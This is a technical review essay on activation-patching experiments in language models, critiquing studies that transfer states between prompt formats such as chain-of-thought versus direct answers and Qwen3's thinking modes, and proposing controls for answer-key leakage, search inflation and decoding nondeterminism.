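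A single head is not always too small to patch, though. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two whole numbers. One head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, and patching it affected the answer far more than patching any other head in that layer. The right size of patch therefore depends on how the model distributes the computation. The search method also affects which heads are found. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year, two ways of corrupting the prompt led them to mostly different heads.

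Moving a head's output between prompts also does not necessarily move the computation. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this with arithmetic, comparisons, dates and similar tasks in three models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one test on Qwen, patching heads from a prompt that adds times into one that subtracts them raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.21. A control donor that did not change the operation raised it by 1.34, so the patch had moved something broader than addition. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer. Sandoval's patch has no comparable control.

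Researchers can test whether patch size is the problem by patching correctly matched positions at several scales, from one head to a whole layer, and recording the logits each time. If a single head is too weak to fix the answer, patching it will still shift the logits partway toward the correct one. If the output breaks down only with larger patches, those patches are probably removing information that the target run needs.

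### Shared features and connections

Sandoval also supports the claim that the templates share a circuit by comparing the two runs without patching. Of the twenty strongest autoencoder features in each run, the runs shared two at layer 7 (10%) and sixteen at layer 10 (80%). Some of the shared features were stronger in the failing run. Sandoval concludes that the error comes from differences in how strongly shared components activate, not from a separate circuit.

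The 80% overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the overlap between two templates that both succeed. Both prompts contain the same question, so many of the same features should be active whatever circuit compares the numbers. Sandoval also did not test whether the individual features affect the answer. The paper gives the same feature numbers with the same amplification for layers 10 and 13. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the same number should refer to unrelated features.

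Sandoval also used an automated method to find the important connections in each run, and reports that the two circuits shared all their main connections. But a coarse circuit can miss whatever causes the errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested a circuit that agreed with its model on 99.3% of the examples the model got right. The circuit reproduced only 14% of the model's 225 errors, and adding 63 components raised this to 75%. Two templates could therefore share every connection in such a circuit and still differ in the parts that produce the mistake.

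### Whether the patch carries the answer

The successful patch was at layer 10, which is evidence against answer injection. When Sandoval converted each layer's state directly to token probabilities, the two runs did not diverge until layer 25. If the patch worked by delivering the donor's answer, patches at later layers should have been more successful, since the answer is more developed there.

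The model may select its answer at a layer other than 25, however. At that layer, the simple run gave the token "9" a probability of 22%, while the Q&A run gave it 0.3% and favoured "both". Since 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9", this shows when the simple run was about to output a number, but not when the model had selected which one. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen selects its answer at layers 14 and 15 of 28, about halfway through. If the relative depth is similar in Llama, the patch at layer 10 of 32 may still come before Llama selects its answer.

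Hindupur and colleagues also found that a patch can transfer the result of a comparison without transferring the number itself. They copied activations from a run that compared 60 with 10 into a run that compared 3 with 10. When the patch worked, the model answered 3, not 60, so the patch had transferred the information that the first number was bigger. In Sandoval's experiment, 9.8 comes first in both the donor and the target, so a patch that transferred only "the first number" would appear to have repaired the comparison.

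One of Sandoval's own pairs could separate these possibilities. The model correctly answers 7.9 when the simple template asks about 7.85 and 7.9, and here the bigger number comes second. If researchers patched from this run into the failing question about 9.8 and 9.11, the answer would depend on what the patch carries:

| What the patch carries | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| A state in which the model compares decimals correctly | 9.8 |
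| "The second number is bigger" | 9.11 |
| The donor's answer | 7.9 |

Researchers would have to match token positions by their role in the prompt and patch only those after the numbers, so that the target prompt keeps its own numbers. If the model then answers 9.11, the patch may have done nothing, so they should also check whether the lead of 9.11 over 9.8 has grown. They can't measure this from the first token because both answers start with "9", but they can add "9." to the end of the prompt and compare the logits of "8" and "11".

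Another useful test would use a donor prompt that asks which number is smaller, provided that the model answers it correctly in the simple template. The donor's answer would be 9.11, so if the patched model correctly answered 9.8 when asked which number is larger, that would rule out answer injection. A failure would be ambiguous, because the patch might also have carried over the word "smaller".

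The failing run may also already contain the right comparison. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to decide which of two numbers is larger, and the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, especially for long numbers. If a probe could read the correct order of 9.8 and 9.11 from the unpatched Q&A run, the fault would lie in how the model turns the comparison into an answer.

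All of these tests need more than one failure. Researchers could generate several hundred pairs of decimals, present each pair in both orders, and keep those that the model gets right in the simple template and wrong in the Q&A template. They could then use half of these to choose the layer and heads, and measure the recovery rate on the rest.

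## From step-by-step reasoning to a direct answer

Sandoval had a single failure to repair, but comparing step-by-step reasoning with direct answers can provide thousands. A model that solves most grade-school word problems by writing out the steps may fail nearly all of them when it has to answer at once. These failures are also format-specific, because the problem stays the same and only the requested form of the answer changes.

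Mehrafarin and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,319 test problems that each take several steps of arithmetic. They used a system instruction to ask instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for either step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, or the final number only. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. Qwen solved 89.2% with one and 19.8% without.

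### Three thousand attempts per problem

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether activations from a chain of reasoning could repair the direct answers. They saved the residual stream at every token of the chain, at every second layer and the last layer. They then gave the model the same problem with the answer-only instruction and replaced the residual vector at the last position of the prompt with one saved vector from the same layer. The model could write up to 400 tokens after the patch, and they took the last number in its output as the answer. They repeated this for every saved vector.

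At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. This is not a recovery rate. It covers all 1,319 problems, including the 115 or so that Llama already solved without a patch. More importantly, it counts a problem as recovered if any one of its patches succeeds, and there are a great many patches. A chain in Llama has about 180 tokens, which at 17 layers makes some 3,060 patches per problem. If each succeeded independently with a probability of only 0.2%, the chance of at least one success would be

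1 − (1 − 0.002)^3060 ≈ 99.8%.

Real patches from the same chain are not independent, but a search this large can bring the headline figure close to 100% even if almost every patch fails.

The individual success rates are more informative. They are much higher than 0.2%, and they vary with the layer and with the token that the vector came from:

| Source of the patch | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
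| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the chain | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of a calculation | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

Patches from verbs and from the first quarter of the chain worked best. This suggests that the patches did not work mainly by delivering numbers, because then the best ones would probably have come from the results of calculations and from the end of the chain, where the answer is available.

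The baseline for these rates is how often random vectors would succeed across all patches. Mehrafarin and colleagues did not measure this, because their control tested only the roughly 65,000 patches that had already succeeded, on 100 problems in Llama. When random vectors of the same length replaced those patches, 20.7% still worked. The researchers left out the failed patches because random vectors might have turned some of them into successes by chance, but a baseline should include those chance successes.

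A random vector's success can depend only on the problem, the layer and the vector's length. If random vectors had worked equally often in place of the failed patches, their overall success rate would have been 20.7%, not far below the rate of about 26% for Llama's real patches. The true baseline is probably lower, since the sample favours problems and layers where patches succeed easily. The vector's direction also matters. Mixing the original direction back in raised the success rate to 33.3% at a cosine similarity of 0.25 and to 67.0% at 0.5.

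### Patches that make the model write out the steps

A patch might also rescue the target by making the model stop following the answer-only instruction, rather than by restoring a computation or delivering its result. The model would then write out the steps, as it does when the prompt asks for them, and solve the problem in text.

Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs after patching into types, which makes it possible to check this:

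| Output | Share, first quarter of chain | Share, last quarter of chain | Correct, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written solution | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations with little text | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| No answer, or noise | 17.1% | 20.5% | 0–3% |

The patched model was right 10.8% of the time when it still gave only an answer, hardly more than the 8.7% without a patch, and 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution. Outputs with some written working account for about five-sixths of all successes, calculated from the shares and success rates for the four quarters of the chain.

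Answer injection probably explains some of the rest. Bare answers were right 8% to 9% of the time in the first three quarters of the chain and 15.3% of the time in the last quarter, where the chain states its result. Correct bare answers make up about a third of the successes from that last quarter.

The results at the last layer also suggest that many patches only start the model writing. A patch there can directly change only the first output token, because later positions don't attend to the last layer's output at earlier ones. Yet Qwen's success rate was highest at this layer, at 35.3%. Researchers could have achieved the same effect without patching, by typing the next word of the chain at the start of the model's reply.

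One published example is a patch at Llama's last layer. The problem is to find the profit on a house that cost $80,000, plus $50,000 for repairs that raised its value by 150%. The model's step-by-step reasoning ended with a profit of $120,000. After the patch, its output began "increases the value of the house to $200,000" and arrived at $70,000, which is correct. The patch contributed one word, and the model then attempted the problem again.

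In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Llama's chain ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems. All but six of these had at least one successful patch. The median success rate was 8.1%, or around 250 successes out of 3,000 patches for a typical problem, which is too many to dismiss as flukes. But a success doesn't show that the state contained the solution, as the title implies, because the patched run could work it out afresh from the problem, which was still in the prompt.

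Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute the differences between tokens to how much information about the solution each token holds. They note that patches from numbers succeeded less often than patches from words even when the model went on to write a full solution, so the contents of the patch do seem to affect success. However, patches from verbs also led to full solutions unusually often (30.4% of the time), which probably explains a good part of the advantage of verb patches.

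A fairer figure than the 99.5% is the share of problems that a single location, defined by a layer and a relative position in the chain, can recover. When the model had enough room to write, the best location in the first quarter of the chain recovered 71% of the problems under one limit on output length and 80% under a more generous one. No single location later in the chain recovered more than 24%. They chose the best location using the same problems, but with 1,319 problems the sampling error is about one percentage point, so the search cannot have added much to the rates.

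Even if the 80% includes every problem that Llama solved unaided, the patch must have corrected at least 78% of the failures. It also brought accuracy close to the 84.6% that Llama reaches with a chain of thought, as we would expect if the patch simply made the model reason in text.

A rescue of this kind provides little evidence about shared circuits, because the target run no longer answers in the format that failed. Its success doesn't show that the model can answer directly using the components involved in step-by-step reasoning. To test that, researchers would have to keep the output in the direct format, for example by ending the prompt with "The answer is" and scoring the next number. The bare answers in the table are the closest available evidence, and their accuracy suggests that most patches helped very little.

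### One feature for every problem

A vector that is the same for every problem cannot supply the answers. If such a vector also raises accuracy, releasing the model from the answer-only instruction must be enough by itself. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* with sparse autoencoders, which Sandoval used to break activations down into features.

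Using 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, the researchers compared the features active at the first step of generation when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with those active when it asked for a direct answer. They then steered the features that differed most, one at a time, and kept one that improved the answers. On the test problems, they strengthened this feature only at the first step.

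| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with steering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

This steering corrected at least 65% of the failures in Llama-3.1-8B. The steered outputs averaged 83 tokens, against 17 for direct answers and 234 for chains of thought, so the model was writing out its reasoning in a shorter form. The baseline of 24.5% is higher than the 8.7% that Mehrafarin and colleagues measured in the same model, perhaps because He and colleagues' prompts did not always stop the model from writing some steps.

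He and colleagues also tried a conventional steering vector built from the same two kinds of prompt. It raised Llama-3.1-8B to 68.4%, nearly as high as the single feature did, but it only raised Gemma-3-4B from 8.4% to 16.2% and had no effect on Qwen3-4B. A better-chosen direction did work on Qwen3-4B, so if they had tested only this vector, they might have wrongly concluded that the model cannot be steered this way.

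The feature seems to reflect more than wordiness. A prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Next", but without calculating anything, activated it less than the direct prompt did. Suppressing 25 related features in Qwen3-4B while it wrote a chain of thought lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the chains were slightly longer than before (479 tokens against 421). A patch that only made the model write at length would therefore not be enough, because the text has to contain useful reasoning. However, the suppression was applied throughout the prompt and the output, so it may also have damaged other abilities.

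Belitsky and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, instead induced step-by-step reasoning in small models by modifying the KV cache. This cache stores the keys and values that a model's attention heads have computed for earlier tokens, so the model does not have to recompute them. Changing the cache once, using vectors built from examples of written reasoning, made the models reason more explicitly and improved their results with the prompt unchanged.

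### A direction for each question

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, returned to vectors specific to each question. They used the same two models on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks: GSM8K, the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, arithmetic and questions about language.

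They began by patching every state of a question's chain into the last position of the direct prompt, as before, but only at three late layers. They called a state "recovering" if the patched model gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. On average, 17% of the states in Llama and 28% in Qwen were recovering.

For each question, they then averaged the recovering states to get a vector *c*⁺ and the failed states to get *c*⁻. The direction for the question is

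d = c⁺ − λc⁻,

rescaled to the length of *c*⁺. With λ = 0, this is just the average recovering state. A larger λ moves the direction away from the failed states. The two averages are close together, about 27° apart in Llama. If they had equal lengths, setting λ = 0.5 would give a direction 22° from *c*⁺ and 49° from *c*⁻.

Instead of adding *d* to the last state of the direct prompt, *z*, they rotated *z* towards it:

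z′ = ‖z‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) ẑ + sin(tθ) d̂] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between *z* and *d*, ẑ and d̂ are the same vectors scaled to length 1, and *t* sets how far *z* is rotated toward *d*. With *t* = 0 nothing changes. With *t* = 1, the value in the main experiments, the formula reduces to z′ = ‖z‖ d̂, so the intervention is a patch that replaces the original state with the averaged direction and keeps only the original length. The intervention was applied once, before the model wrote anything, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen.

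The table gives the average accuracy over the 25 tasks and the average length of the output:

| Condition | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Rotated to average recovering state | 80% | 17 | 82% | 18 |
| Rotated to question's direction (λ = 0.5) | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
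| Rotated to average failed state | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Rotated to average direction for the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

The directions outperformed the chains they came from, with about a tenth of the text. They led to the correct answer on 64% of the questions that Llama had failed under both prompts, and on 70% of those that Qwen had failed. The failed states came from the same chains and layers, but they made the models perform much worse than no intervention. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the benefit, even though the average included the test questions.

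Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions the direct prompt's representation space contains a direction that leads to the answer, and that a chain of reasoning is not the shortest way to reach that answer. However, they needed the correct answer to find the direction.

### How the answer key can enter the direction

Mehrafarin and Konstas decided which states were recovering by comparing each patched output with the benchmark's answer key. On a yes/no task, selecting states this way could by itself produce very high accuracy, even if the states contain nothing about the question.

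Suppose a chain has 170 states and the question is whether a statement is true. Each state equals either *m* + *u* or *m* − *u*, as if by the toss of a coin, where *m* is the same in all states and *u* pushes the model towards answering "True". If the correct answer is "True", the recovering states are those with *m* + *u*, and the direction with λ = 0.5 is

c⁺ − ½c⁻ = (m + u) − ½(m − u) = ½m + 1½u.

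If the correct answer is "False", the recovering states are those with *m* − *u*, and the direction is ½*m* − 1½*u*. Either way, the direction pushes the model to the correct answer. Accuracy would be 100%, and all of the information would come from the answer key. This rescue is an answer injection, with the answer coming from the experimenters' sorting of the states rather than from the donor run.

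In this toy example, the average failed state would make the model wrong every time. Averaging over a task with equal numbers of true and false statements would cancel the *u* terms and leave only *m*, so the task-level direction would do no better than guessing. The results of the two most striking controls are therefore as consistent with this example as with a real direction towards the solution. The failed states control for the chain and the layer, but Mehrafarin and Konstas also used the answer key to select them.

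Qwen's results on the six tasks with two possible answers look a good deal like the toy case:

| Task | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Average single patch | Question's direction | Average failed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions | 72% | 95% | 56% | 100% | 13% |
| Web of Lies | 58% | 95% | 31% | 87% | 11% |
| Navigate | 68% | 87% | 53% | 91% | 34% |
| Causal Judgement | 56% | 55% | 45% | 86% | 28% |
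| StrategyQA | 69% | 74% | 51% | 92% | 29% |
| Sports Understanding | 70% | 75% | 39% | 92% | 14% |

A typical patch made Qwen less accurate than the direct prompt on each of these tasks, and only 46% of the patches produced the correct answer. Steering directions built from the same states, sorted by the answer key, averaged 91% accuracy. Some of the states may well contain the answer, especially late in chains that end correctly, so the average patch understates what the best states can do. But on Causal Judgement the chains were right only 55% of the time, and it is hard to see how they could have supplied the information needed for 86% accuracy.

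After rotation to the average failed state, Qwen answered between 11% and 34% of yes/no questions correctly, whereas guessing would get about half right. Either it systematically gave the wrong answer, which requires information about the right one, or it often gave no usable answer. The published accuracies do not distinguish these cases because a missing answer also counts as wrong.

For each task, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe to tell recovering states from failed ones and tested it on unseen questions. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, but Qwen's probe scored only 0.52 on Causal Judgement, even though the directions worked well there. The same thing would happen in the toy case, because the recovering states would push towards "True" on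 some questions and "False" on others, leaving nothing in common for a single probe to detect.

On the other tasks, recovering states evidently have something in common, but it need not be the solution. On Web of Lies, for example, only 13% of the patches in Llama succeeded, far fewer than guessing would achieve, so many of the failed ones probably produced no answer. A probe could score well there by detecting which states lead to an answer of any kind. Mehrafarin and Konstas did rule out a simpler explanation, that the probes only detect a state's position in the chain. When they shuffled the labels among states at the same position, newly trained probes scored only about 0.55 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen.

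An experiment with weaker rotations shows that part of the gain does not depend on written reasoning. With *t* = 0.25, the models still answered in about one token, but Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 54% and Qwen's from 52% to 56%. Such short answers leave no room for written steps, so the rotation must have changed which answer the models gave. On Boolean Expressions, the models wrote only two or three tokens per question even with the full rotation.

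The choice of layers makes this more likely. At layer 29 of 32, few layers remain to process the rotated state, so the rotation mainly determines the first token of the output. In Qwen, rotating to the average recovering state worked slightly better at layer 27 (85%) than at layer 25 (82%), with even fewer layers left. When the possible answers are "Yes" and "No", the first token usually determines the answer. The same concern applies to the 16 multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is one letter, although a random state is less likely to produce the correct letter when there are more options.

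### Why arithmetic is different

On GSM8K, the first token is seldom the answer. Rotating to the question's direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, with an average output of 39 tokens, and Qwen's from 20% to 83%, with 52 tokens. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama answered 121 under the direct prompt. After the rotation, it wrote that it would add $21 and $50, then wrote "$21 + $50 = $71".

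If the direction had supplied 71, the model would not have needed to write out the sum. Multistep Arithmetic, a task with long expressions to evaluate, shows the same pattern. With the direct prompt, the models solved almost none of these problems. With the directions, Llama solved 82% and Qwen 74%, using 55 and 66 tokens of working. So the explanation that fits the patches on GSM8K, that they release the model from the instruction to give only the answer, also fits the directions on this task.

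The task-level averages support this. They had little or no benefit on most tasks, but these two were the exceptions:

| Task | Model | Direct prompt | Task-level direction | Question's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama | 9% | 32% | 86% |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 20% | 44% | 83% |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Llama | 0% | 48% | 82% |
| Multistep Arithmetic | Qwen | 2% | 44% | 74% |

Activations averaged over more than a thousand GSM8K problems can still contain a tendency to start calculating. This tendency would help less on a yes/no task, because a direct answer is already right more than half the time.

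The answer key may still have contributed to the rest of the gain without injecting a number. A chain of 172 tokens gives Llama 172 patched attempts at each GSM8K problem at a given layer, and only the successful ones enter *c*⁺. Their average could encode a good way to begin the solution, such as the word "add". The model would then do the arithmetic itself, but from a first step selected because it led to the correct answer. With chain of thought, the model gets one attempt and no help from the answer key, so comparing the two overstates how much better the directions are.

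The single feature that He and colleagues steered was fixed before testing, so it gives a rough idea of how much is possible without the answer key. Their study and the one by Mehrafarin and Konstas both tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on a logic task about the order of three objects, with somewhat different prompts. On GSM8K, steering the single feature raised accuracy to 73.3%, not far below the 86% reached with question-specific directions. On the logic task, it raised accuracy from 50.8% to 61.6% with 53 tokens, while the question-specific directions raised it from 51% to 87% with 14. More of the gain on the logic task therefore seems to come from something specific to each question, and the answer key could be contributing to that part of the gain.

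Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict a question's direction from the direct prompt alone, which would remove the need for the key. Accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt. This first attempt may have been too weak, but the same result would also be expected if much of the useful information came from the chain or the key and was never in the prompt's last state.

Two controls that need little compute would distinguish between these explanations. The first is to start the reply in an unmodified run with the first word the model writes after the rotation, then let the model continue. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the rotation, the direction contributed nothing beyond that word. The word would often be the answer itself on a yes/no task, and usually the beginning of a calculation on GSM8K.

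Researchers could also test the method by replacing the answer key. They could pick a wrong answer for each question, count a state as recovering if its patch produces that answer, and build the direction as before. If the model then gave the chosen wrong answer about as often as it now gives the right one, the method could produce whatever answer the researchers chose. Alternatively, they could count a state as recovering if its patch produces the most common answer among that question's patches, without using the key. Any improvement over the chain of thought would then have to come from the model.

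## Thinking on or off, and choosing or eliminating options

Some newer models have built-in step-by-step reasoning that can be turned off. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, writes its reasoning between two tags before it answers. To turn thinking off, the chat template adds an empty pair of these tags after the prompt (Hugging Face, *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, 2025). *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses this setting to study failures in both modes, since each solves some problems that the other gets wrong.

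The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas" or "at least 300 words". With thinking on, the share of prompts on which Qwen3 met every constraint fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, depending on the model's size. But 10% to 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of constraint by how thinking affected them. Thinking consistently hurt performance on nine "precision" types, which mostly depend on exact form. It mostly helped with five "planning" types, which involve counting or coordination across the whole response. Across all Qwen3 sizes, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points on precision constraints.

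Part of this contrast is guaranteed because the same results determined the labels. However, four Hunyuan models from Tencent that were not used in the sorting also showed it. Much of the precision penalty is associated with longer answers, and it shrank to about 2 points when the paired answers had similar lengths.

### Patching before the model writes anything

The patching experiment covered 59 planning failures and 156 precision failures in four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For planning failures, the donor run had thinking on and the target run had it off, and for precision failures these settings were reversed.

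Senthil Kumar saved the donor's activations while the model read the prompt. Each patch then replaced the outputs of the attention heads or the MLP in one layer with the saved ones while the model read the target prompt, at every position up to the end of the shorter prompt. The model then generated a complete new response without further intervention. A program removed any reasoning between the tags, and the IFEval checker tested whether the rest met the constraint that had failed before.

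Answer injection is unlikely with this kind of checker, because no single token can make a response 300 words long or keep commas out of it, and the donor run had not yet written any text when Senthil Kumar saved its activations. But many texts satisfy the same constraint, so a new response can pass by luck. In one failure, Qwen3-1.7B wrote two poems that ended with "(Word count: 300)", although the checker counted 247 words. Almost any version with another stanza or two would have passed, whereas a multiplication problem has only one correct answer.

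At least one patch restored 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures. Each failure had 56 to 80 patch attempts, and trying so many could have inflated these figures, as it did for patches from written-out chains. Here the inflation is moderate, because 77% to 78% of attempts succeeded on the failures that at least one patch restored. The average patch therefore restored about 41% of the precision failures and 23% of the planning failures.

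Senthil Kumar suggests that the information needed for precision is often already present when the model has read the prompt, while some of the benefit for planning arises later, in the reasoning text. The experiment supports neither part of this explanation, because the patches should have had no effect at all. The explanation is still plausible, since a patch at the prompt cannot supply a plan that the donor run only worked out afterwards.

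### Why the two prompts give the same activations

The prompt with thinking on is the beginning of the prompt with thinking off. Call its tokens p₁ to pₙ. The other prompt consists of the same tokens followed by the empty tags. Because the tags come last, they cannot affect anything before them. At every layer,

h_off(i) = h_on(i) for all i ≤ n.

The patches covered exactly these positions, so they replaced each activation with a copy of itself, apart from rounding. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a more limited case, in which patching the first layer does approximately nothing at positions where the two prompts have the same tokens. In Senthil Kumar's experiment, the same is true of every layer.

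The recovery rates look like those of a patch without an effect. The table gives the average share of failures restored by one patch, including patches of the whole residual stream:

| Model | Planning: attention | Planning: MLP | Planning: residual stream | Precision: attention | Precision: MLP | Precision: residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.2% | 31.4% | 31.9% | 31.3% |
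| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 58.3% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 20.1% | 19.8% | 37.4% | 37.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 43.5% | 43.4% | 44.4% |

The success rates are almost equal for replacing the whole residual stream and replacing one layer's attention output, although the first normally changes far more. Successes also clustered by problem. Almost half of the precision failures never recovered in 56 attempts, and the rest recovered under most patches. If each patch had an independent 41% chance of restoring a failure, nearly every failure would have recovered at least once. The observed pattern is what one would expect if the patched runs were mostly repeats of the same unpatched run.

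A repeat can pass when the original failed because greedy decoding (temperature 0), which Senthil Kumar used, does not guarantee the same text every time. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the response. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's response changed from the 58th token onwards when it processed eight copies of a prompt together instead of one.

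Senthil Kumar's own results contain a hint of this. The random seed should have no effect on greedy decoding, but the gap between the two modes varied by up to 0.55 percentage points across three seeds. The experiment also selected problems that one run had failed and another had passed, and some of those failures were probably narrow enough that a repeat run could reverse them.

Rounding could also explain why precision failures recovered more often. The target runs had thinking on for precision failures and off for planning failures, so the precision runs generated long reasoning in which small differences had more room to grow. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size, in the same 16-bit number format that Senthil Kumar used. On a set of maths problems, the standard deviation of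 a response's length averaged 2,774 tokens for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model and 53 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning.

The simplest control is to repeat each failing run without a patch, using the same software and settings. If about 41% of the precision failures and 23% of the planning failures passed on the repeat, the patches would have contributed nothing. Senthil Kumar doesn't report this control, or any test with random or mismatched patches.

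A real test would have to use positions where the modes differ. In both modes, a closing tag comes just before the final answer, but it follows the reasoning in thinking mode and an empty block in direct mode. Researchers could copy the state at this tag from the thinking run into the direct run. If this fixed planning failures more often than rerunning direct mode without the patch, the state at the tag must contain some of the plan. Even then, the modes may not be entirely separate strategies, since *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3 still shows signs of reasoning with thinking turned off.

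### Swapping states between choosing and eliminating

*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) patched activations between two prompts that do differ before the patched position. In one prompt, the model must reason step by step and pick the correct options of a multiple-choice question. In the other, it must reason and pick the wrong ones. Both prompts have the same answer key, but models often get a question right under only one of them.

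Gao and colleagues added a new, untrained token to the end of each prompt and padded the instructions so that the token was always in the same position. They ran both prompts on a question and saved the residual stream at this token. They then ran each prompt again, replacing the token's state with the one from the other prompt across a range of layers, and let the model write its reasoning and answer. They used 50 training questions to choose the layers where the states from the two prompts were easiest to tell apart, without looking at accuracy. These were layers 11 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B.

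They tested 4,607 questions from 17 subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 1,015 Chinese medical questions from MedQA. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons:

| Model and questions | Choosing | Choosing, with swapped state | Eliminating | Eliminating, with swapped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen, MedQA | 77.1% | 80.3% | 74.4% | 77.5% |
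| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% | 69.2% | 68.7% | 72.4% |
| GLM, MedQA | 75.9% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 77.9% |

The net gains are 3% to 17% of the original failures. Most of these failures were not format-specific. The accuracies and the published overlap between them imply that Qwen got about 11% of the medical questions right only when choosing and 8% only when eliminating. Gao and colleagues do not report how many of these the swap corrected.

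Rounding is a less likely explanation here, because the responses to 40 questions were almost identical across five random initialisations of the new token.

The scoring is a greater concern. Each accuracy is a strict majority over two wordings of the same instruction, with ties counted as wrong, so the model must answer a question correctly under both wordings to get credit. Suppose it gets 82 of 100 questions right under each wording, but only 77 under both. If a swap made the errors under the two wordings overlap more, the score could rise to 80 even if accuracy under each wording stayed at 82. However, an appendix describes the same figures as averages over the two runs. If that description is correct, this problem does not arise.

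### A strategy or a preferred letter

Because Gao and colleagues swapped states in both directions, their results rule out a complete transfer of the donor's behaviour. If the model gave the donor's answer, or fully adopted the donor's way of answering, the two accuracies would change places. Qwen's accuracy when choosing answers to medical questions would have fallen from 77.1% to 74.4%, but it rose to 80.3%. The swap also cannot mainly transfer the letters the donor was about to select, because a successful elimination run selects the three wrong letters, and promoting those would make the choosing run worse.

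The swapped state could still carry a partial signal for the correct letter. Each run would then combine its own signal with the other's, and both could become more accurate. Voting gives a similar benefit without patching. When Gao and colleagues combined the four unpatched runs for each medical question, accuracy was 80.2% in Qwen and 78.9% in GLM, about as high as with the swap, or higher. Combining the four swapped runs instead raised it to 81.6% and 79.5%, a gain of about 14 questions in Qwen and 6 in GLM.

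Such a preference can exist before the model writes any reasoning. In a separate test with a different prompt structure, Gao and colleagues ranked only the tokens A, B, C and D at the model's last layer. The top-ranked letter was correct on 87.2% of the medical questions for Qwen and 79.8% for GLM.

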